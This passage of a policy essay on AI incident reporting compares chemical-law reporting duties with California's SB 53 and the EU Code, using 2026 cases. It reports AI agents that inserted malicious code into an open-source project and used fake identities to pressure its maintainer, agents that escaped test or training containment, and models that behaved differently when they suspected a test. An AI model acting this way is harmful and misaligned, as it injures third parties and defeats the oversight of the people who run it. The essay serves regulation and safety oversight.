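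Neither judgment is an incident under California's SB 53, because nobody was hurt and no model deceived its developer. Both belong in the transparency report due at a model's release, which the company can include in a system card. So these cards are no longer purely voluntary, although the law requires only a summary and Anthropic chooses how much more detail to give. In Europe, Anthropic has signed the Code of Practice, so it must give the AI Office the full results by the day of release.

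Under the copied clause, the reporting period would begin earlier, when someone at Anthropic understood the test result, whether or not the company planned a release. EPA gives exposure little weight when the possible harm is serious enough, and by that standard the Opus 5.5 result looks reportable.

Anthropic would still have a decent defense, which worked for Elementis, that the agency already knew about the hazard, because earlier Claude models had reached the same threshold. For a chemical, EPA would ask whether the new study found the effect at a lower dose. The nearest equivalent to dose for a model is probably the user's skill. If Opus 5.5 could help people with less training than earlier models required, that would be new information. If it only matched those models, Anthropic could say the result confirmed a known hazard, and the agency could reply that a new model is a new product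 with its own reporting duty.

The Mythos 5.2 judgment is harder to classify. The law would require companies to report a "substantial risk", and a model that gives significant help to a well-funded attacker might pose one long before it crosses CB-2, which is Anthropic's own threshold. A company that decides its model is below such a threshold may therefore think it has nothing to report when the law would require a report.

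### How two readers of the same tests could disagree

Part of the difficulty is the wording of the threshold. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' documents, reports in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 in its safety framework. The definition used to describe assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now a model must be able to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic called the change a clarification. But a model could greatly help such a team without replacing the specialists, so readers using the old and new wordings might reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

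Fixing the wording would not end the disagreement. In an invented example, testers divide a weapons project into five stages, and a model gets each stage right in 80 percent of attempts. The first reader multiplies the five chances and finds that the model completes the whole project only 33 percent of the time. This reader concludes that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, because no world-leading specialist is that unreliable.

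The second reader points out that a well-funded team would check the work and try again. With three attempts at each stage, the chance of completing all five stages rises to 96 percent, which looks a lot like replacing the specialist.

Both calculations are correct, but the readers disagree about whether the team would notice a failed stage. That depends as much on the team and its laboratory as on the model, and the only way to test it directly would be to let someone try to build the weapon.

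In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepted Anthropic's judgment on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

In 1991 EPA handled this kind of disagreement by telling companies to send the alarming result and attach their reasons for discounting it. The EU's Code similarly requires signatories to submit both the results and their argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In California, readers get a summary written by the company that made the judgment. Redoing the second reader's calculation would require the success rate at each stage, which a summary need not include.

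### A finding made by a government

In late July, AI agents acted against real targets during a routine hacking evaluation run by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Dunton (2026) reported on August 6, in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve it. Two of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took the unsanctioned actions, and Mythos 5 carried out the attack on the open-source project.

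*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute found 19 actions outside the task's limits in 10 of the 122 runs it reviewed. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters against misuse. The setup resembles a high-dose toxicology study, which finds an effect more easily but provides less evidence about ordinary use. The institute knew of no real-world harm. It still called the episode "a serious security incident", according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*.

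Anthropic probably did not have to report the attack to California. Nobody was injured, and the fake identities were used to deceive the project's maintainer, whereas SB 53 covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". Under the EU's Code, the attack looks like a near miss, which has no deadline for reporting incidents. Anthropic might still have had to revise its safety report if its case for Mythos 5 relied on the assumption that the model would not behave this way.

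The copied clause would probably have required a notice from Anthropic around the end of August. The British government institute's knowledge would not have excused Anthropic, because section 8(e) excuses a company only if it knows that the American regulator itself has been "adequately informed". EPA's exemption for published information would not have helped either, because Anthropic was planning to study the transcripts of the test itself.

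If an American government laboratory had run the test, Anthropic's position would have been stronger, but still not safe. For eight years, EPA inspectors didn't know about their agency's order on GenX, so it can be risky to assume that one office knows what another does.

Whether an agency was "adequately" informed could matter more than whether it was informed at all. In October the institute published a follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, for which it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. In its own assessment that month, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". An agency that had read only the August announcement would have known about the attack but not that warning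 the model had failed to reduce attacks in the replays.

Anthropic also searched its records, which section 8(e) does not require. After four other incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during hacking tests, it scanned past transcripts for similar cases. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents, which is some evidence that the method works, and no others as severe. This result is less reassuring because the reviewer was from the same model family as the models under review.

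### The OpenAI training run of September 20

On September 20 an OpenAI agent that was learning to search the web using an offline copy found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools.

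The pause lasted until October 1. The Jakarta Post carried Reuters' report of the restart, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), on October 24. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it can now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

This probably wasn't a critical safety incident under California law, but if it was, OpenAI had to report it by October 5. The law's exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception does not apply, because the model was in training. The state would still have to show that the model deceived OpenAI and that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Exploiting a gap is not clearly deception, and visiting a chatbot is far less serious than the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that would count as a catastrophe.

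The finding might also reach the state through the quarterly summary of risks from internal use, but it is unclear whether training counts as "internal use." Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company assesses the risks of released models and, "in some cases," of internal ones that might circumvent oversight. The September model did get around a control, but OpenAI could argue that a model still in training has not been deployed even internally.

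European rules may have a similar gap. An unreleased research model carried out most of OpenAI's earlier and more serious incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* noted that the EU's reporting rules may not cover such a model. The same doubt applies to the later incident. The AI Office may still learn of it, because the office has asked OpenAI for all instances of models breaching containment.

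Under the copied clause, the notice would have been due on October 20 if the incident showed a substantial risk. The best evidence that it did is OpenAI's own response. The company halted work on its best models, which a developer does not do lightly, and explained that its safety case, its argument for why the training was safe, had relied on the model being unable to reach the live internet. DuPont's decision in 1981 to move women away from PFOA is similarly hard to reconcile with its claim that there was nothing to report. However, the OpenAI incident caused no known harm and the access was limited. A rule that treated every precaution as evidence of a reportable risk would also discourage companies from taking precautions.

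OpenAI had published its account by September 26, within six days. That was well within the 15 days California allows and the 30 days in the copied clause, but longer than the 72 hours New York will allow from January.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor. The weights became public on November 4, twelve days after the announcement, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

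All of these numbers were disclosed voluntarily, including the 90.5, which is in effect a result for a version that Moonshot decided not to release. A company in California that shelved its most dangerous version would not have to publish that version's result.

Governments had tested the previous model, Kimi K3, themselves and did not need a notice from Moonshot to learn about its capabilities and safeguards. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* explains that the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined K3 after its release on July 16, with the weights due to follow by July 27. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking but ahead of another leading Chinese open-weight model, and its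 safeguards did not stop it from helping with hacking.

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with enough computing power, wherever they are based. It is uncertain whether Moonshot meets that threshold, and it would have to publish a risk assessment only if it also had more than $500 million in revenue. Collecting a penalty from a company in China could be difficult. The EU's computing threshold for models offered in Europe is ten times lower, so Moonshot is more likely to have to notify the AI Office. Unless it has signed the Code, it has to hand over test results only if the Office asks.

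Section 8(e) treats importers as manufacturers, so under the copied clause, an American cloud company that offered Kimi to its customers might have to report. It would have to disclose what it found in its own tests, but not scores it had read about in the news. It could therefore avoid finding anything to report by not testing the model.

The reporting deadline is the other problem. If Moonshot had finished its tests on the day of the announcement, its notice would not have been due until November 22, eighteen days after the weights became available for anyone to download.

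### Where the rules disagree

The table gives the most likely answers for each finding. From January 2027, New York and Illinois will use California's definition of an incident (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*), so their rules would change the deadlines but few of the answers.

| Finding | California incident report (to Cal OES, 15 days) | California transparency report (to the public, at release) | EU rules (to the AI Office) | Clause copied from section 8(e) (to a federal agency, 30 days) |
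|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 reached the lower weapons threshold | No | Yes | Yes, by release | Probably, unless it only confirmed a known hazard |
| Mythos 5.2 stayed below the higher threshold | No | Yes | Yes, by release | Arguable |
| Mythos 5 attacked a software project | Probably not | No separate report | No incident deadline; perhaps an updated safety report | Probably, by about the end of August |
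| OpenAI's model reached the internet | Probably not | Not unless OpenAI releases the model | Probably only on request | Arguable, by October 20 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking scores | No | Only if Moonshot is a large frontier developer | Probably a notification; results on request | Arguable, and hard to enforce |

California's incident rule probably covers none of the five entries, since none caused the required harm or clearly met the test for deception. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event points to a greater risk, until someone has investigated. The law therefore makes reporting depend on information that the report is supposed to produce. Section 8(e) avoids this problem by requiring only evidence that "reasonably supports" a conclusion.

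California's emergency office had a fair point when it told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident. The institute's 122 runs produced 19 unsanctioned actions, and developers run far more tests. An office that received a notice about each such action could soon have a backlog like EPA's. But a law could cover some of these findings, rather than none, without covering every incident.

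The European and Californian rules both require developers to report the weapons findings, although only the AI Office receives the full results. Unlike those rules, the clause copied from chemical law would require a developer to report a bad result even if it never released the model.

The copied clause also has the most "arguable" entries, because its standard is broad and each company applies it to itself. Anthropic and OpenAI could each have written a credible memo explaining why no notice was due, much as DuPont's lawyers did.

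### What the companies published without being asked

In these cases, voluntary disclosure worked better than the law. OpenAI disclosed the September incident within a week, and Anthropic searched millions of transcripts and reported what it found. But both companies were already under investigation or intense public scrutiny, and their earlier behavior was less impressive.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems, and OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its own agents were responsible. According to The Next Web's account of OpenAI's technical report, the first warning came in late May, when an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their test environment, but even a further alert in June did not stop the evaluation. In September, Mission Local says, Reuters connected OpenAI to another incident from May that the company had not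 disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

Companies also decide how much outsiders can examine. OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face episode, but only for the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, Mission Local reports. The researchers agreed not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Companies may also fail to publish what they promised. On September 14, six days before the training incident, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, the watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control.

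A 30-day reporting period that began in late May would have ended in late June, some weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. But under the copied clause, the period would have begun only if the information reasonably pointed to a substantial risk. OpenAI's staff would have been the first to judge whether it did, and they had let the evaluation continue after seeing the models get out.

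## What carries over from chemicals to AI, and what does not

A law copied from section 8(e) would have left most of the AI findings of 2026 open to argument, because each developer would have been the first to judge its own results. Chemical companies have judged their own results this way since 1977. Their record supports one claim about each of four parts of a reporting duty: what triggers it, who notices a missing report, how the law treats a late one, and who reads the reports. All four claims apply to AI to some degree, but most need changing first.

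### A list of results, with a general standard behind it

A reporting law should name the results that companies must report, because a company that judges the importance of its own bad results will often find a reason to discount them. EPA and the chemical industry have argued about what counts as a "substantial risk" since the 1970s, but anyone can apply EPA's table of lethal doses in a few minutes.

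Vague wording has caused the same trouble in other industries. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine US industries. When the federal road-safety regulator was unclear about which documents on defects it wanted, carmakers denied that there were defects or gave confusing answers. One later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had raised.

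Companies can also exploit precise wording. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then did not report thefts where the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this gap, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. So a list also needs a general standard to cover what its drafters missed.

A list is harder to apply to AI because AI has nothing like a lethal dose. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities but concedes that benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, are hard to translate into levels of risk. Models also improve until they all score near the top of a benchmark, which is then no longer useful for comparing them.

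The claim still holds if the list describes experiments and events instead of scores. "Beginners did significantly better at a weapons task with the model than without it" means the same thing for a weak model and a strong one, as does "the model got out of its test environment". The agency would still have to revise the list. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends starting with a few severe kinds of event and reviewing the criteria regularly. It cites California's data-breach law, which legislators have amended several times to add new kinds of data, such as biometric identifiers.

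South Korea's guidance for financial companies goes further, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). It requires a report to the supervisor whenever there is a concern that an AI incident may occur, without any further judgment by the company. Frontier developers employ people to identify such concerns, so the same rule might require them to file a report every day.

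### Discovering a report that nobody filed

EPA learned about DuPont's 1981 blood results from a lawyer who was suing the company. A reporting duty works poorly unless somebody outside the company can find out what the company didn't report.

Released AI models look easier for outsiders to test than chemicals. Anyone with an account can test one, usually for much less than a two-year rat study costs, and the British and American institutes examined Kimi K3 without waiting for a notice from Moonshot. But outsiders can't test a model that its developer keeps in-house, and OpenAI's incidents of July and September both involved unreleased models. Most outsiders also can't switch off a commercial model's safeguards.

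Employees can see things that outsiders cannot, but they risk retaliation if they speak up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers it studied suffered retaliation, and that fear of it had discouraged more than 40 percent. Because the study covered only people who came forward, these figures leave out everyone who stayed silent. It recommends paying whistleblowers a share of the resulting penalty, perhaps the 10 to 30 percent that US financial regulators pay. Under California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, that share would be $100,000 to $300,000, which may not make up for losing a job at a leading AI company.

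Records are a more promising source. DuPont's evidence fitted on half a page, but AI developers' test systems log much of what a model does, and an auditor with access could search millions of transcripts, as Anthropic did. Automated searches still miss things. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents.

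Outside testing makes a company's failure to report somewhat easier to discover for released AI models than it was for chemicals, but the failure is just as hard to discover when a model is unreleased. The EU's fixed date for a safety report doesn't solve this, because the report isn't due until the day of release.

### Old findings that are still worth having

The 1991 audit brought in studies that EPA did not know existed, but the penalty for each additional study fell to zero once a company reached the $1 million cap. This suggests that a regulator can get old findings by lowering the penalty, provided that each additional finding still carries one.

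AI findings go out of date faster than chemical findings, which weakens the case for another audit. A rat study from 1981 still mattered in 1991 because people were still using the chemical, but a 2024 test of a model that the company has since withdrawn may be of only historical interest. OpenAI's staff saw the early signs of the Hugging Face attack in May, and that information was most useful in the next few weeks. Some old findings do stay useful, because people keep using models whose weights they have downloaded, and a record of how one model got out of its test environment may reveal a gap that the next model could use.

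The claim therefore holds for fewer findings and over a much shorter time. A permanent reduction in penalties for companies that report within weeks would matter more than an amnesty after 14 years. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly proposes reduced penalties or immunity for a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, discloses it promptly and corrects it, with exclusions for certain serious or bad-faith cases. Those exclusions would need to be written carefully, because similar ones in EPA's self-audit policy gave companies with the worst findings little reason to disclose them.

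### Reviewers before deadlines

EPA's backlog of more than 3,000 notices is the best evidence that a reporting duty needs reviewers with a deadline. But reviewers will mostly miss their deadlines without enough money. Congress set deadlines for EPA's chemical risk evaluations, and EPA (2022) told legislators that it had finished only one of the first ten on time. It also said that funding for its chemicals program had stayed largely flat since Congress amended TSCA in 2016.

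Once money is taken into account, this claim carries over to AI better than any of the others. Regulators would be short of skilled people because developers can offer higher pay. Gailmard and colleagues compare the US AI Safety Institute's 2024 budget of $10 million with the $4 billion that Anthropic received from Amazon alone.

A regulator can also show that it reads the reports it receives. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates incident-reporting systems partly on whether officials have published records of receiving or handling specific incidents since 2024. EPA would have done badly on a similar measure between 2019 and 2021, when it posted only one notice.

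### Test results that depend on the tester

Toxicologists largely agree on how to dose rats and count tumors, though they argue about what a rat tumor means for people. AI testers have no similar agreement on how to test models, and their results depend on elicitation, the effort they put into drawing out what a model can do, for example by giving it tools, more attempts or more time.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how much this matters. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger limits on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased scores on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by about 12 percentage points on average. Scores rose by a similar amount on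 Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but hardly changed on a medical benchmark.

The mathematics result rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The hacking results are more worrying for regulators because all ten models tested on a set of 71 tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so the study couldn't establish how good they were. The testers told each model whether it had solved the task, which is fairly realistic because a real attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked.

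Suppose a law required developers to report any model that solved half of a set of hacking tasks. A developer that spends little on testing might get 45 percent and have nothing to report, while one that spends ten times as much testing the same model gets 57 percent and has to report it. Both results are honest, so a company that wants to stay below the threshold can spend less on testing and never have to hide a result.

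*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about a test setup unless it explains how the testers drew those capabilities out. Developers do not always explain this well. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework half marks for showing that its tests matched the efforts of likely attackers. The framework listed suitable techniques but offered no evidence that they were enough.

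A model may also behave differently if it detects a test, a problem that doesn't arise when chemicals are tested on rats. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous tasks in which its visible reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. This difference doesn't prove that suspicion made the model behave better, and the study found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one case the model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" answer in a simulated test, then took the dangerous action anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

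A test that finds a dangerous capability is usually stronger evidence than one that finds none. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it has the ability to do so, at least under those conditions, but if it fails, the testers may only have stopped too early. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability. It cites a model that reliably gave instructions for building bombs when asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the model's release.

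Regulators should expect some false alarms, because a test result that indicates a dangerous capability can exaggerate the real-world risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it is unclear whether tests for chemical and biological risks overstate or understate them, partly because studies of actual weapons development are rare, expensive and legally difficult.

### Speed, secrecy and weights

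Thirty days is a larger share of an AI model's life than of a chemical's. McFadyen and colleagues' list of tested models includes five that OpenAI released between November 2025 and March 2026. A developer could find a danger, release the model and be well into building its successor before an agency that works like EPA began reviewing the report.

Publication is also riskier for AI than for chemicals. Someone who reads in ChemView that a solvent causes liver tumors can avoid the solvent, and seldom learns how to harm others. A full account of how testers got a model to plan a virus could serve as instructions, and the *Singapore Consensus* notes that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities can be sensitive to share. But secrecy has drawbacks too, and chemical companies often claimed more of it than they could justify.

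The hardest difference to deal with is that released model weights can't be recalled. Once people have downloaded them, they can copy them indefinitely and remove the model's safeguards. Chemicals can't always be recalled either, as the contamination of the Cape Fear River shows, but a manufacturer can at least stop releasing more. A report that arrives after a model's weights are released can help others prepare, but it comes too late for the developer to reconsider the release.

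The small number of AI developers makes regulation easier. With perhaps 15 companies to watch, an agency could assign a few specialists to each and learn how that company tests its models. But it would be hard to keep reports anonymous, and if one cooperative developer stopped reporting, the agency would lose a large share of its information.

### Who would receive the reports, and what they could do

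In 2024 two groups of researchers described possible systems for reporting dangerous capabilities. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell governments about their models and training runs. Developers would also share information about dangers and safeguards with each other and with independent experts. Only companies that contributed information would receive any from their rivals, which would give companies a reason to join. A government could respond to a report by running more tests, and a rival could check whether its own model had the same problem.

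Kolt and colleagues also warned that a legal duty to disclose test results might deter some developers from testing rigorously, the same argument Wagner made about chemicals. They proposed safe harbors modeled partly on environmental law. A safe harbor addresses only part of Wagner's point, because it removes a legal penalty for reporting but customers and investors may still react badly.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes a coordinator, preferably in the US government, to receive findings from developers, outside testers and government laboratories. The coordinator would sort the findings and pass the serious ones to whoever could act on them. The proposal draws on interviews with 66 experts and on the way security researchers report software flaws.

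In one hypothetical example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The coordinator passes the report to the US cybersecurity agency, which repeats the test and alerts the National Security Council while the developer tightens its security. Over the next year, government agencies use the model to find and repair weaknesses, so when a hostile state builds a similar model, its attack achieves little.

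The plan gains time, and it works only if attackers don't yet know about the ability or can't get a model that has it. Biological threats have fewer quick fixes. A government could ask companies that make DNA to screen their orders more carefully, but protecting people takes longer than patching software.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that testing a model for dangerous capabilities may itself be illegal. A tester who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets may break the law by receiving them, and the only way to confirm a recipe for a banned substance may be to make it. A duty to test would therefore need exemptions for testers.

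Both proposals were published while Biden's executive order was in force, and O'Brien and colleagues doubted that the order's legal basis could support a permanent reporting system. Since Trump revoked the order, most proposals have focused on incidents. Robusto (2025), in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, asked Congress for a voluntary national hub. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a system for reporting adverse events, like those drug regulators have. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, had already suggested an investigative board to find the root causes of serious AI incidents.

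Gailmard and colleagues see an advantage in requiring reports after a real event, because this leaves the company less discretion than assessing its own risks does. That is true, but the regulator then has to wait for the event. Sidhu and colleagues describe an unsettled dispute over whether companies should have to report near misses. Wei and Heim cite one health care estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm, so including them would greatly increase both what a regulator could learn and how much it had to read.

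### A specimen duty

The draft below tries to combine what worked for chemicals with the changes AI needs. It would apply to large frontier developers as California defines them. "The agency" means a federal body with its own technical staff.

1. Before a developer gives its staff general access to a new model, and again before release, it tests the model for help with weapons, hacking ability and evasion of human control. It uses at least the methods and effort that the agency prescribes, and files the results whatever they show.
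2. The developer reports within 72 hours if a model significantly improves people's performance on a weapons task, breaks into a realistically defended network without human help, or acts outside its permitted environment.
3. Within 15 days the developer reports any other information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a model could cause severe harm or materially help someone else to cause it. It may attach its doubts but may not wait to resolve them.
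4. If the developer plans to release a model's weights, the test results must reach the agency at least 30 days earlier.
5. A developer that reports on time pays no penalty to the agency for what the report reveals, and the report is not an admission of fault. People who have suffered harm can still sue.
6. Findings already in the developer's files when the law takes effect are due within 90 days, free of charge. Later, once and without advance notice, the agency may open a six-month audit in which each overdue report costs $50,000 plus $5,000 for every month of delay, with no cap.
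7. Within ten working days of receiving a report, the agency decides in writing whether to ask questions, run its own tests, warn others or close the file. It publishes the number of overdue decisions every quarter.
8. Within 90 days the agency publishes the names of the developer and model, the kind of danger, and its decision. It withholds details that would help an attacker but shows them to vetted outside experts.

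**Testing.** The first clause removes the advantage that section 8(e) gives a company that never tests, and the minimum effort requirement stops developers from staying under a threshold by testing superficially. Prescribed tests can become a formality, and developers may tune their models to pass them. The agency should change the tests often and treat a clean result as a sign that the developer has done the required testing, not as approval of the model.

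**The list and the general standard.** The list means that companies don't get to decide whether to report the clearest cases. The second clause would have required OpenAI to give notice of the escapes its staff saw in late May, and that notice would have come about six weeks before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The clause would also have covered the September training run and Mythos 5's attack on a software project. The general standard covers dangers that nobody has thought of yet, and companies will argue about it, as chemical companies have argued about theirs since 1978. The list leaves out a company's own precautions, such as pausing a training run, so that companies aren't discouraged from taking them.

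The fourth clause gives the agency a month's warning before model weights are released, but no power to block the release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was announced only twelve days before its weights were released. A month may be too short to protect a hospital network, but it is long enough to repeat the most important tests and warn the network's operators.

Protecting developers from fines for what their reports reveal removes a reason to call a finding inconclusive. The protection does not cover private lawsuits, because a company could otherwise escape its neighbors' claims by reporting to a regulator first. The remaining risk of lawsuits will make some developers' lawyers cautious about what goes in writing, and no wording can completely avoid that.

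Developers hand over their existing findings without penalty, because it would be unfair to charge them for silence that was legal at the time. The later audit covers reports they should have made and didn't. A company would pay $170,000 for a report that is two years late. If the ordinary penalty were $10 million, a company that cared only about money should confess if it saw more than a 1.7 percent chance of having to pay that penalty. Under California's maximum of $1 million, the chance would have to exceed 17 percent, so the audit would bring in few reports unless the ordinary penalty were high. If there is no cap on a company's total audit payments, it always has some reason to leave out irrelevant files.

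**Review and publication.** The agency will probably miss some deadlines, as EPA did. Publishing the number of overdue decisions would at least reveal a backlog while it was still small. Customers and researchers can use the public record to see which model had which kind of problem, and the vetted experts can judge whether the agency's decision was sensible. A thief would also learn from the record which models are worth stealing, but developers' system cards already reveal much of this.

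### How many people the agency would need

No agency has run this system, so any estimate of the workload depends on assumptions. In the moderate case below, ten developers each complete six rounds of tests and file 24 notices a year. In the heavy case, 15 developers each complete ten rounds and file 100 notices. The heavy case is plausible, given California's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times.

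The number of follow-ups comes from chemical reporting, where the EPA estimated in 1995 that it received about 2.2 a year for each initial notice. The hours per item are guesses, as is the assumption that one notice in ten leads to a full investigation with new tests.

| Task | Moderate: items | Moderate: hours | Heavy: items | Heavy: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a round of test results (80 hours) | 60 | 4,800 | 150 | 12,000 |
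| Assessing a notice (20 hours) | 240 | 4,800 | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| Reading a follow-up (4 hours) | 528 | 2,112 | 3,300 | 13,200 |
| Full investigation (400 hours) | 24 | 9,600 | 150 | 60,000 |
| Total | | 21,312 | | 115,200 |

At 2,080 paid hours per reviewer a year, the agency would need about 10 reviewers in the moderate case and 55 in the heavy one, plus managers, lawyers and security staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July, which is between the two. Investigations take up roughly half the time in both cases, so the estimate depends most on how often the agency decides to test a model itself.

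The cost looks manageable. Based on EPA's figures, each hour its staff spend on notices costs about $126. If AI specialists cost twice that, the heavy case would cost about $29 million a year, or $1.9 million per developer. That share is about 0.4 percent of the revenue of a company that only just qualifies as large. The agency could charge it as a fee, as New York plans to do.

If an agency instead allowed 7.1 hours for each notice, as EPA does, and had no other work, it would need less than one full-time employee in the moderate case.

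### The case for voluntary reports or liability

Aviation provides the best argument against mandatory disclosure. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff have voluntarily sent more than 2 million reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1975. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally can't use them to punish anyone. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely both teach an industry about its mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because people report less when they fear punishment.

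Supporters of a voluntary system could add that OpenAI and Anthropic told the public more in 2026 than the law required. India has taken a similar view in its guidelines, which deliberately separate reports to a national AI incident database from penalties, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance*.

But the aviation model drew few participants when the US railroad regulator copied it. NASA ran that program too, and only 23 of about 800 railroads took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be much keener to join, since they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Anonymity would also protect an AI developer less than it protects one pilot among thousands. Kolt and colleagues admit that readers could sometimes identify a developer from the tests it describes.

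Some evidence also supports compulsory reporting. Wei and Heim cite a study in which consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1 percent where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. A voluntary channel would still be useful alongside mandatory reporting, especially for near misses and for engineers who want to describe a problem without accusing their employer.

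Liability for the harm their models caused would give developers a reason to look for dangers, and nobody would need to define a reportable result, as a disclosure rule requires. The neighbors' lawsuit cost DuPont far more than EPA's penalty did.

But that lawsuit came only after years of exposure. The threat of liability also weakens as the possible harm grows. A company worth $20 billion that causes $100 billion of damage can pay at most a fifth of it, so it has too little reason to prevent the rest. Liability alone also does not solve Wagner's problem, because a developer that never tested has no damaging files for a court to demand. Liability is a better substitute for reporting when the harm is modest, the victims know who caused it, and the developer can afford to pay.
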